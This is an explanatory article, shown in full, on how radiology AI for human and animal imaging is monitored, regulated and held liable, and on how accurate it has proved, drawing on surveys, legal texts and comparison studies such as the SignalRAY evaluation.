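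The MASAI trial tested a mild form of dividing work between AI and radiologists, in which software decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two. The main evidence for a stronger form, in which AI decides some cases alone, is a calculation by Agarwal and colleagues. They used their experimental results to work out who should decide each case for the best balance of accuracy and cost. The calculation assigned most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to AI without a radiologist, and few to a radiologist using AI.

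This is a serious but narrow challenge to the idea that a specialist should read every study with AI's help. The calculation covered two broad types of chest abnormality, used a model published in 2019, measured accuracy by agreement with five experts and didn't follow any patients. A newer model would probably handle more cases alone, unless radiologists also learned to use it better. Agarwal and colleagues found that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimates with their own, many more patients would be best served by a radiologist and AI together.

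## Who notices an error and who answers for it

If AI handled some cases alone, as Rajpurkar and Topol suggest, hospitals would lose both a second look at those patients and the radiologists' reports they usually check the software against. Radiologists would still notice false alarms among the studies the software flagged, but hospitals might discover a missed finding only when the patient came back ill and someone reopened the old X-ray.

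Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would catch enough of these errors, because few people report problems with medical devices. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends auditing AI against pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or later scans. Checking against outcomes doesn't depend on another reading of the image. For example, a hospital could look up everyone diagnosed with lung cancer and check whether the software had cleared an earlier X-ray. But a cancer may take years to become apparent, and the software would meanwhile keep clearing similar X-rays. Faster signals, such as the shifts in daily performance that Vara's system tracks, can show that something has changed but not which patients have a wrong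 report.

### Re-reading a random sample

The most direct substitute is for radiologists to re-read a random selection of the studies that the software has cleared, as Nash and colleagues propose. How many they need to re-read depends on how rare a miss the hospital wants to rule out. Suppose they re-read *n* studies and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all cleared studies really contains missed disease, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

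$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a hospital re-reads 3,000 of its AI-cleared studies and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of all its AI-cleared studies contain missed disease. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

That is a lot of work for a single hospital. At the rates Leiden measured, the software would clear between 3,450 and 4,600 of the hospital's chest X-rays a year. Re-reading 3,000 of them would take between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the time saved that year. If radiologists re-read only one cleared X-ray in 20, reaching 3,000 would take 13 to 17 years, and a software update or a new scanner could make the earlier results irrelevant.

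Radiologists also miss abnormalities when they re-read images, and a larger sample can't fix that. If they would spot only 70% of the abnormalities that the software overlooked, 3,000 re-readings that found no misses would rule out a miss rate of about 1 in 700, not 1 in 1,000.

Chest X-ray software may not need such a large sample. In the earlier example with a sensitivity of 99%, between 1 in 43 and 1 in 100 "normal" reports were wrong, so a few hundred re-readings would turn up several misses. Radiologists would then mainly have to judge how serious the misses were. Breast screening needs a far larger sample. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 of the mammograms the software had tagged as normal. To show that the miss rate is no higher than that, they would have to re-read about 23,000 of these mammograms without finding any cancer.

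The required number of re-reads doesn't grow with the number of patients, so re-reading adds relatively little work to a national programme that clears a million studies. Twenty hospitals could also share the work by re-reading 150 studies each, but their combined result can hide a fault at one hospital. If the software missed disease in 1 in 200 cleared studies there, that hospital's radiologists would have nearly an even chance of finding no misses among their 150.

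The Royal College of Radiologists wants a single national monitoring system for AI in the National Health Service (NHS), where clinicians could report errors and other departments would quickly hear about them. The College argues that this would also ease worries about companies "marking their own homework". In September 2026 a national commission recommended continuous real-world monitoring of healthcare AI, according to the College's *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026).

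### The American practice parameter and Assess-AI

In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) has built its own monitoring system, but it depends on the human report. In 2026 the ACR's governing council approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a set of recommendations written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under these recommendations, each hospital or practice should set up a group to oversee its AI, with at least one physician qualified to use the software. The person who proposes a new tool should not sit on that group. Before relying on a tool, the practice should test it on local images against targets agreed in advance. Afterwards it should monitor the tool's performance and may also track how often each user overrides the software.

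All of this assumes someone reads the images. The parameter defines a "qualified end-user" as a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and judge whether its output is valid. It advises against communicating or permanently storing AI results unless that person has incorporated them into the normal report. Another passage allows some flexibility, advising practices to consider whether results go straight into the patient's record or only after review.

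The parameter is not law, and its preamble warns against using it as a legal standard of care. The Iowa Supreme Court accepted a similar disclaimer in 2013, when it declined to treat another ACR standard as a national rule. But in an Arizona case, a concurring opinion called such professional standards useful for deciding what care a doctor owed. A hospital that ignored the parameter and let software report alone might still have to defend that decision in court.

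The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry for monitoring imaging AI after hospitals have started using it. Hospitals send it the software's results and the radiologists' reports, with patients' identities removed. A large language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry measures how often the software and the report agree. If the software flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist described none, the hospital can review the case. It can also compare its figures with those of other hospitals that use AI for the same purpose. According to the ACR, the registry covers 12 uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain, blood clots in the lung and misplaced tubes.

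This could reveal drift much sooner than waiting for patients to be harmed, and with little extra work, because the radiologists have already written the reports. But on its support page, the ACR calls the findings taken from these reports a "surrogate ground truth" (American College of Radiology), and those findings can be wrong. The registry would record agreement if a radiologist and the software overlooked the same tumour, or if radiologists had simply stopped checking the software. *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics* (American College of Radiology) reports that the college is still working out how to extend the registry to models that draft whole reports. The problem would be worse with those models, because the report used to check the AI would contain the AI's own words.

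If software reported alone, Assess-AI would have no human report to compare with the software's output. A hospital could have radiologists re-read a random sample of studies and submit their reports, but it would then have to pay for thousands of readings again.

### What British law allows

Monitoring would not make autonomous reporting legal in Britain. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a trained human operator to be responsible for the clinical evaluation of each X-ray or CT scan. Under the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in September 2024, software may assist that person but "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle a dispute over what the regulations mean. But the Care Quality Commission, which enforces them in England, takes the same view in its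 advice on an NHS website. Nash and colleagues, who see benefits in autonomous reporting, also conclude that the law prohibits it and would need amending.

The rule doesn't guarantee that a specialist reads the image. The human operator can be a trained radiographer, and the regulations cover only ionising radiation, so they don't apply to ultrasound or MRI. They also don't measure how carefully anyone looks before signing.

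Since October 2024 the regulations have also required hospitals to keep a list of the software they use to help interpret these images. It must include the current version and the year it was installed. Without this list, a hospital might not be able to tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

Data protection law adds another obstacle. Nash and colleagues describe Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation as a right to opt out of fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and they count a diagnosis as one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces that article with looser rules for most automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on health data. Nash and colleagues want AI-generated reports to be labelled as such and patients to be able to opt out. A hospital would then need enough radiologists to read the images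 of every patient who opted out.

### Certification and human oversight in the European Union

In the European Union, a company can already sell software that reports alone. Vara's certification covers normal screening mammograms in 32 European countries, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Certification doesn't override national rules on who may issue a medical report, which helps explain why ChestLink can apparently report alone in Vilnius while a physician in Leiden must validate its results.

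Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Oxipit and Morales both treat the Act as a bar to removing the physician, but its high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they would apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

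It is also unclear whether Article 14 will require a human to check every image. Oversight measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which implies that some high-risk systems will have considerable autonomy. For one use, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features, the article requires two people to verify each match before anyone acts on it. The general rule contains no such requirement, although the legislators evidently could have included one.

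A human who only monitors the software still doesn't fit parts of the article well. That person can stop a system whose performance is getting worse, but can't override a wrong "normal" report without knowing that it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they think effective oversight often needs real-time correction as well as systemic monitoring. They also warn that a badly designed system can give humans responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

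I think monitoring could satisfy Article 14 for clearly normal screening mammograms, where misses are rare and the service can quickly return to full human reading. The argument would be much weaker for chest X-rays of hospital patients, where missed disease may need treatment within hours.

### What the FDA has authorised

American law is more restrictive of products like Vara's. FDA clearance lets a company sell a device for an intended use, and for radiology software that use is to help a physician. The agency's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 AI device authorisations up to December 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). None of these authorisations is known to let software report radiology studies without a physician.

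That does not appear to have changed in 2026. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the FDA authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter. Only two created new categories, one for classifying neurological conditions and one for assessing burns. The clearances in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), announced on 30 November, cover software that helps physicians find lung nodules and measure calcium in the heart's arteries.

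Software that drafts whole reports had not reached even that stage by June. Hospitals were using it only in approved research studies, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). That month, the FDA gave Aidoc's First Read a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale. Aidoc's design still leaves final approval to a clinician.

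The petition that the American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA commented on in February would loosen the rules for assistive software. The ACR explains that a company with one cleared detection, diagnosis or triage product could launch similar ones without FDA review if it monitored them after sale. A human still reads the images in all of those categories, so granting the petition would not allow software to report alone.

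Clearance restricts what companies may sell and claim more than what doctors may do. The ACR's parameter, for example, allows that a practice might make an informed decision to use triage software "off-label" for diagnosis. State laws on who may practise medicine are another barrier, and Katz suggested changing New York's.

Katz's plan to have radiologists read only the mammograms that AI calls abnormal would require changes to federal rules as well as New York's. Mondaq's *FDA Modernizes Mammography Regulations, Provides Facilities With Eighteen-Month Compliance Deadline* explains that the FDA and some state agencies certify mammography facilities under the Mammography Quality Standards Act, which Congress passed in 1992. The federal regulations require a physician with specified training and experience to interpret mammograms.

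### Who pays for a missed tumour

Under the ACR's parameter, practices and their physicians bear liability for the care they provide with AI. According to Nash and colleagues, makers of commercial radiology AI also typically state in their instructions that the healthcare professional who uses it is responsible for every resulting decision. It is hard to see how that would work if no professional saw the image.

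The main alternatives are the company that made the software and the hospital that chose to use it. The Royal College of Radiologists also mentions proposals to split liability between the manufacturer and the hospital, or between the manufacturer and the government. There is little case law. Courts in Britain and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, published in 2020.

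*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that under European law, a patient who sues a radiologist must show fault, harm and a link between them, while liability for defective equipment does not depend on fault. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software.

The patient would still have to show that the software was defective, and one missed tumour may not be enough. If a company truthfully advertises 99% sensitivity, it has told buyers to expect some misses. A run of misses on one type of scanner would be better evidence, but a patient could point to it only if somebody had been monitoring the software. A hospital that skipped monitoring might be easier to sue for negligence, since British and American professional guidance now recommends monitoring.

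### How jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI

Researchers have tested how ordinary people assign blame when AI assists a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality. In one case, the patient had a brain bleed.

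| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, people judged a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI much more harshly than one who had worked without it. Bernstein suspects that people imagine AI is nearly perfect, which would explain why information about its errors made them more forgiving.

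The order of reading also affected how people assigned blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people considered a case where AI flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist reported none. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading the scan first, which Pesapane recommends as protection against anchoring, may therefore also protect radiologists in court, though it takes more time.

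Countries without lay juries may show a similar pattern. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated the doctor's decision from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable). German courts usually rely on physicians as independent experts. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the German physicians gave an average rating of 6.03 if the doctor followed the advice and 5.31 if the doctor rejected it. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, following or rejecting the advice made little difference to the rating. The study concerned a treatment decision rather than an image, but its results suggest that experts, too, blame doctors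 for rejecting AI advice.

Participants in these experiments read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. Every case also involved a patient who had come to harm. Nobody sues a radiologist for correctly overruling an AI's false alarm and sparing a patient an unnecessary scan, so the many times this happens never reach a court.

If real courts behave similarly, they will give radiologists a reason to accept whatever the AI reports. Dismissing a flag is legally risky, and Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns that patients will face needless follow-up and anxiety as a result. Agreeing with a wrong "normal" is safer, because jurors were no harsher on a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too. This incentive weakens the case for specialist oversight. Changing liability law might improve radiologists' checking as much as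 changing the software would.

### What patients want

Opponents of autonomous AI often point to public opinion. The figures that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% support for AI in radiology and 5% for autonomous AI, come from a poll reported in the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The college commissioned the polling company J.L. Partners, which surveyed 1,021 adults in Great Britain online in December 2024. They were members of the public, not a sample of radiology patients, and chose the statement closest to their own view:

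| Preferred arrangement | Share |
|---|---|
| A radiologist examines the scan, using AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently, without a radiologist's input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The 80% is everyone who chose any form of AI, including the 5%. People could pick only one statement, so the poll shows that few prefer autonomous AI, but not how many would refuse it. The 36% who wanted AI to work first and a doctor to check afterwards accepted a larger role for software than the college's emphasis on clinical oversight might suggest.

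Doubts about the technology explain only part of the result. In the same poll, 47% believed that AI could already analyse scans in place of a radiologist, which means many people who thought it capable still wanted a doctor involved. People with a long-term health condition, who are likely to have more scans, were also less comfortable with AI in healthcare than healthy people (32% compared with 41%).

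In a survey of 924 American patients attending breast-imaging clinics in 2023 and 2024, 74% accepted AI alone or as a second reader, according to HealthDay's *Most Women Support AI Assistance in Mammogram Interpretation* (2026). Because that figure combines the two arrangements, it can't show how many would accept a mammogram report that no radiologist had checked. Black respondents were less likely than others to accept AI. *Patient Views on AI in Radiology* describes another survey, in which support fell sharply when AI acted without a doctor taking responsibility.

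The British poll's question did not mention waiting times or software that reports only clearly normal images, so a hospital with a long backlog would need to ask its patients a more specific question. Someone who generally prefers a radiologist might choose differently if the radiologist's report would take six weeks and the software's would arrive the same day.

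## Who reads animal images and what rules apply

When a dog with a cough comes to a veterinary clinic, the general practitioner who examines it usually also takes and reads the X-ray. The vet already knows the dog's history and can start treatment minutes after seeing the image. But the vet also vaccinates, operates and cleans teeth, and has no specialist certification in imaging.

Most general practices rely on X-rays and ultrasound, according to Vet Times' *Decisions, decisions* (2026). An ultrasound result depends heavily on who holds the probe, so X-rays are easier to send to someone else for an opinion.

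### When a specialist reads the images

If the general practitioner is unsure, the clinic can pay to send the images to a specialist over the internet, a service called teleradiology. Vetology, an American company that sells both AI reports and specialist readings, offers specialist readings within two hours for urgent cases and 24 hours for routine ones. Its competitor Vet's Choice Radiology advertises on the *Partners/Affiliates* page of the American College of Veterinary Radiology (ACVR) that it works around the clock and doesn't charge for late reports. Vetology's promised times are far shorter than the 30 days that many British patients wait for an X-ray report. For animals, the larger obstacle is that somebody has to decide to consult a specialist and pay for the reading.

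There are also very few specialists. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Veterinary specialists in the U.S* (2024) lists 660 ACVR diplomates at the end of 2023. Of these, 139 are radiation oncologists, who treat cancer, which leaves about 520 imaging specialists for the whole country. The Mayo Clinic alone has about 400 radiologists for human patients. Vet's Choice says its team includes over a hundred board-certified radiologists, so a single company may employ a sizeable share of the profession.

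The shortage dates back to at least 2018. That August, the ACVR had 70 job listings, 60 of them in private practice, but only 43 new diplomates had qualified the year before, according to AVMA's *Specialists in short supply* (2018). The European College of Veterinary Diagnostic Imaging (ECVDI) certifies the equivalent specialists in Europe.

### What the AI products offer

John Craig, who runs the veterinary AI company MetronMind, told a conference in October 2025 that eight companies worldwide sold AI for reading animal X-rays. Their products range from yes-or-no answers to detailed written reports, according to Nolen's *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine*. A yes-or-no program might only tell the vet whether a dog's heart is enlarged. A written report describes the findings, draws conclusions and may recommend what to do next, much as a specialist's report would.

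Some companies sell both AI reports and specialist readings. According to NVS's *Embracing AI*, Vetology's British distributor offers an automated report and a traditional specialist reading as two services. A clinic can get the AI report within minutes, then order a specialist reading if the case still looks doubtful. The general practitioner decides which cases are doubtful, and has less reason to order a specialist reading when the AI report is reassuring.

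Vetology recommends that vets read the X-rays themselves first and use the AI report as a second look, the order that best protects against automation bias. MetronMind marks each report "Ready for review", and a vet must clear or edit it before it becomes final. Even with these measures, a busy vet can still skip studying the image.

Vets also need to remember the products' gaps. Veterinary Practice News' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Veterinary Radiology* describes AIS RapidRead, which looks for more than 50 findings in the chest, abdomen and limbs of dogs and cats. At the time of the article, it could not compare an X-ray with earlier ones and did not assess the pelvis, spine or skull, so it would not have reported a broken pelvis in a dog hit by a car.

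The American Animal Hospital Association's article *AI radiology tools in vet med* reports that 39.2% of veterinary staff use AI, with imaging and record keeping tied as the most common purposes. In most clinics that use AI for imaging, it assists someone who is not a specialist. If the vet reads the AI's report but not the image, the AI is the primary reader.

### The 2025 position statement

The ACVR and the ECVDI published a joint position statement in March 2025. Its full wording, in ACVR's *Artificial Intelligence*, includes three claims that bear on who should read the images:

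- People should always use AI with "a qualified veterinary professional in the loop".
- Board-certified radiologists are "best suited" to evaluate the output of computer-aided diagnostic tools.
- No commercial product for diagnostic imaging meets the colleges' standards.

The colleges' statement doesn't require a specialist to read every study, although some trade accounts describe it that way. The colleges don't define "qualified veterinary professional", which ordinarily covers any licensed vet. They call specialists "best suited" but don't exclude other reviewers. A general practitioner who reads an X-ray with AI and never consults a specialist would therefore meet the "qualified veterinary professional" condition, though not in the way the colleges think best.

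In another respect, the statement is stricter than its reputation. Under the colleges' four standards, a product must keep patient data secure, disclose its method and its training and test sets, allow monitoring after a clinic has installed it, and follow the transparency principles that regulators have published for medical AI. Systems that don't "should not be used in veterinary practice". The colleges also write that no imaging product on the market meets the standards, so taken literally, the statement rules out all of them. Yet the colleges also advise vets to "exercise caution when using AI", which would be odd advice if they wanted vets to avoid these products altogether. They may have meant the standards mainly as a demand on companies.

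The ACVR's AI committee had not endorsed any X-ray software by October 2025, according to Craig, who sits on the committee and heads a company that sells such software. Veterinary radiologists also have a stake, since a clinic that trusts its AI may buy fewer specialist readings. Neither interest explains the colleges' position very well, because the colleges support AI development and ask mostly for information that any careful buyer would want.

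Other veterinary organisations also describe AI as an assistant and leave the final decision to the vet, according to *Curriculum framework for artificial intelligence literacy in veterinary education*. Brundage (2026), in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, argues that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Specialists may have some protection against automation bias in their own field, but a general practitioner who uses an AI radiologist lacks the expertise to notice its mistakes. The mammogram experiments suggest that even specialists have limited protection.

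### Selling AI for animals in North America

The FDA does not require premarket approval or notification for animal devices, so an American company can start selling AI for animal X-rays without showing it to a regulator. Companies that make devices only for animals don't have to register with the agency or report problems after sale. They are responsible for making sure their products are safe, effective and properly labelled, and the agency can act against a product that is misbranded or adulterated. But the agency has to learn about a problem before it can act, and it can only encourage vets and owners to report one.

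The American Association of Veterinary State Boards, whose members license vets in the US and Canada, explains the legal position in *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025). The FDA has no legal authority to require premarket notification for animal devices, so only new legislation could change this. Vets may generally use human devices on animals, but when the FDA clears a program for human chest X-rays, it does not consider the program's use on dogs. In Canada, medical device rules don't apply to veterinary devices, and a company doesn't have to tell the health ministry that it plans to sell a device for animals only.

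Under these device rules, a company could sell software that reports every animal X-ray by itself, without the authorisation it would need for human X-rays. The restrictions on autonomous reading of animal images come from the rules that govern vets.

### What licensing boards expect of vets

The AAVSB compares AI to a scalpel. Licensing laws regulate what a vet does with a scalpel but not the scalpel itself. It also compares AI to drugs that vets prescribe for uses no regulator has approved, where the vet has to weigh the likely benefit against the uncertainty. On this view, responsibility for using AI appropriately "rests entirely with the Licensee".

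The AAVSB rates the risk of particular uses of AI to help boards judge them. It considers AI radiology medium risk if a vet reviews the results and high risk if no vet does. Unreviewed use also raises the question of unlicensed practice, because most licensing laws reserve veterinary medicine for licensed people. The association suggests that boards may want to consider whether this question applies to developers, or to vets who let AI replace their judgement.

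Like the colleges' statement, the AAVSB allows any vet to do the review, but it expects that vet to understand the images. For example, a general practitioner with no training in MRI should not rely on AI to make a diagnosis from an MRI scan. The AAVSB also says a skilled expert should always be available to review questionable results. General practitioners would then handle routine cases, with a specialist on call for difficult ones.

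The paper advises boards and does not bind vets. Boards also find it hard to see how vets use AI day to day, because much of a board's work starts with a complaint and only half of boards regulate clinics. An owner whose dog's lung tumour was missed can complain only after learning that it was visible on an earlier X-ray.

The two colleges are less definite than the AAVSB about who would be responsible for such a mistake. They write that legal responsibility "has yet to be determined" but will probably fall partly on vets. Both positions can be right, because a licensing board can discipline the vet whatever the software's role, and a court might still make the company pay some of the damages.

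The College of Veterinarians of Ontario, the province's regulator, agrees with the AAVSB on the vet's duties. In *Use of Medical Devices Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the College tells vets that once they choose to use AI, they accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It also suggests questions for the seller, such as how the company trained and tested the AI, how well the AI performed, and how the company monitors it now.

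The AAVSB foresees that consulting AI could become so common that a vet who does not use it falls below the expected standard of care. Vets who do use it should be ready to justify agreeing or disagreeing with its output. The association compares this to disagreeing with a specialist, when the vet records the reasons and discusses them with the owner.

### Britain and the European Union

British rules also focus on the vet. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), which regulates the profession in the UK, agreed its advice on AI in April 2026, according to its *Standards and advice spring 2026 update* (2026). It decided to apply its existing code of conduct to AI instead of writing new obligations. In *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice*, the RCVS tells vets that it would be inappropriate to "wholly delegate" clinical decisions to an AI tool, and that a human in the loop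 should always take responsibility.

The RCVS also expects the person using the tool to understand the subject well enough to assess the output. It does not mention specialists, but a vet who can't interpret an MRI scan would struggle to assess an AI report on one. If neither the vet nor the seller can answer basic questions about a tool's scope, training and data storage, the vet should consider whether using it is compatible with the code.

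The British Veterinary Association, which represents vets, wants the authorities to go further. In its December 2025 policy, the association notes that the UK has no AI legislation specific to the veterinary sector and calls on the RCVS and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, a government agency, to actively regulate veterinary AI tools. It says the directorate already has the power to consider regulating veterinary technologies, and both bodies have indicated that they are looking at the subject.

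The British Veterinary Association (BVA) expects risk to rise steeply as AI becomes more autonomous, and it placed automated diagnosis near the top of its risk pyramid when it launched its AI policy (BVA, 2026). The policy generally accepts a human on the loop as a form of oversight, but requires a human in the loop for any task that involves professional judgement. Interpreting an X-ray plainly involves such judgement, so letting AI report on its own the X-rays it considers normal would conflict with the policy, even for the most obviously healthy animals.

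About 21% of British vets in clinical practice use AI, according to a survey by the British Veterinary Association (BVA). A later survey found that 46.6% of vets worked somewhere without an AI policy, and about a third did not know whether their workplace had one. Vet Times' *BVA launches toolkit to support vets in using AI safely and ethically* (2026) reports that the association responded in November with a template that clinics can adapt.

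The British law that forbids autonomous reporting of X-rays covers only the medical exposure of people, so it doesn't protect animals. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a medical device as something intended for use on human beings, and the AI Act treats diagnostic software as high-risk largely by reference to that regulation. Software that reads only animal images therefore doesn't need the certification that Oxipit and Vara had to obtain.

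### What companies disclose about their products

With no regulator checking the software, vets depend on what companies choose to publish. To measure how much this was, Brundage, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, searched conference exhibitor lists, business databases, app stores and Google in November 2025 for AI products on sale to North American vets. The search produced 1,353 records and, after exclusions, 71 products. Of these, 19 were for imaging, 47 mostly wrote or summarised text, such as consultation notes, and five had other specialised uses.

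Brundage saved a copy of each company's website and scored it against 25 yes-or-no items adapted from standards for human medical AI. The items covered training data, testing, known risks and instructions for users. A product earned a point only for specific, verifiable information. A claim of "world-class accuracy" earned nothing, and neither did a percentage without supporting detail such as the number of cases or a citation to a study.

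The average score was 6.4%, or fewer than two of 25 items. Brundage found none of the information for 45 of the products, so the other 26 must have averaged about 17.5%, or four to five items each.

Text products made up two-thirds of the sample and lowered the average. Imaging companies disclosed more, though still not much. The table shows Brundage's percentages as numbers of products.

| Information available to the public | Imaging (19 products) | Text (47 products) |
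|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed evidence or accuracy figures | 7 | 1 |
| A test set separate from the training data | 5 | 1 |
| Confidence intervals | 3 | 0 |
| Known failure modes | 1 | 0 |
| A check for bias | 1 | 0 |
| Species, breed, age and sex of the training animals | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters more for animals than it would for people because a Chihuahua's chest looks so different from a Golden Retriever's. The AAVSB gives the example of a program that was trained on skull images from few breeds and mistakes an English Bulldog's normal anatomy for several diseases. A vet can't find out from any of the 19 companies' public documents whether the software was trained on enough Bulldogs.

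Even the seven imaging products in the first row may have evidence for only part of what they do. Brundage found that companies often cite a study of one task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs, while selling a product they say can identify dozens of other problems.

The audit measures openness, not accuracy, so an excellent program with an uninformative website would score zero. Brundage reviewed only public documents, and some companies may share test results with serious buyers. Brundage did all the scoring alone. Rescoring 14 products a week later gave nearly the same results, but that shows only that one person applied the rules consistently. No independent panel has validated the scorecard, and websites may have changed since the audit. The highest reported score, 55.6%, also does not correspond to any whole number of items out of 25.

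Despite these limits, a vet would have trouble following the AAVSB's advice to avoid AI products whose performance data is not readily available. For 12 of the 19 imaging products, the vet would have to ask the company for that data.

The AAVSB also recommends that vets get the owner's written consent whenever they use AI to help make a decision about an animal's care. The vet should explain how the company trained the software, its known limitations and how far a human is involved, and should offer a human-only alternative. Ryan Appleby, a veterinary radiologist who chaired the two colleges' joint AI committee in 2023 and 2024, told AAHA that informed consent is arguably impossible at present because vets don't have the information they would need to give owners.

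## How accurate veterinary imaging AI has proved

Vets have few published tests of how often these products are wrong. *Deep learning for diagnostic and clinical decision support in companion animals*, a systematic review from 2026, found accuracies of up to 99% when a program only had to choose between two answers. In an experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography*, Yoon and colleagues trained neural networks that distinguished normal from abnormal chest X-rays with an accuracy of 92.9% to 96.9%. But the systematic review found that researchers had rarely tested programs on images from other clinics or on new patients as they arrived.

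Two recent tests of commercial products are more useful to a vet, and their conclusions are almost opposite.

### One product against 11 specialists

*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) tested SignalRAY, a program from the Texas company SignalPET, against 11 board-certified veterinary radiologists. More than 2,300 clinics use the program, including about 5% of US clinics. The researchers randomly selected 50 X-ray studies (40 of dogs and 10 of cats) from a hospital's archive and ran them through the software in July 2022. Each radiologist reported on about half of the studies and knew the animal's age, breed and symptoms, while the software had only the images.

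The software labelled each item on a list of possible findings "normal" or "abnormal". The radiologists wrote ordinary reports, which were then converted to the same list, with any finding missing from a report counted as normal. The correct answer was the majority vote of all the readers who had assessed the images, including the software. By that standard, 84% of the findings were normal.

The table applies the results to 1,000 findings, of which 160 are abnormal.

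| Reader | Abnormal findings caught | Abnormal findings missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalRAY | 110 | 50 | 47 | 90.2% |
| Most accurate radiologist | 125 | 35 | 54 | 91.0% |
| Radiologist with the median accuracy | 138 | 22 | 102 | 87.5% |
| Someone who calls everything normal | 0 | 160 | 0 | 84.0% |

Ndiaye and colleagues conclude that the AI performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist, which is true of its accuracy but not its sensitivity. Its sensitivity was only 68.8%, and just one of the 11 radiologists missed a larger share of the abnormalities. The AI was more accurate than the median radiologist because its specificity was 94.4%. It raised 55 fewer false alarms and missed 28 more abnormalities, and because accuracy weights both errors equally, this counts as a net gain of 27.

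Some of those false alarms may not have been mistakes. Suppose two of six radiologists mention an old, healed rib fracture and the other four leave it out. The majority verdict is then "normal", so the two more thorough radiologists are each counted as having raised a false alarm.

The figures are also calculated per finding rather than per animal. The researchers collected 16,434 judgements, or roughly 50 to 60 per report, so an average animal had eight to ten abnormal findings, of which the software would miss two or three. It would usually flag something else in the same animal, and a human could then look at the whole study. The 68.8% sensitivity is therefore not comparable with the 99% sensitivity of software that sorts whole chest X-rays in people.

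Specificity has the opposite problem. If a healthy animal has 50 findings to check and false alarms occur independently, the chance that the software flags none of them is:

$$0.944^{50} \approx 0.056$$

Software that cleared only animals with no flagged findings would then clear about one healthy animal in 18. False alarms probably cluster in certain images, so the real share would be higher, but 94.4% is still much less impressive for clearing healthy animals than it sounds.

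Ndiaye and colleagues also divided the disputed findings into easier and harder ones by how much the readers disagreed. The software had the highest accuracy of any reader on the easier findings, at 92.7%. But 91% of the easier findings were normal, and the software caught only 57.8% of the abnormal ones. On the harder findings its accuracy was 70.1%, less than the 75.4% it would have scored by calling them all normal.

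### The dispute over the method

Four months later, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) published a commentary on the study under the same title. Their main objection is that the software helped decide the answers used to mark it. If six radiologists split three to three over whether a dog's liver is enlarged, the software's answer breaks the tie and is marked correct either way. No surgery, post-mortem or follow-up established which answer was right.

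The objection is sound, but it applies to the radiologists too, since each of them helped set the answers used to mark their own reports. This probably inflated everyone's scores, but it may have distorted the comparison between them less.

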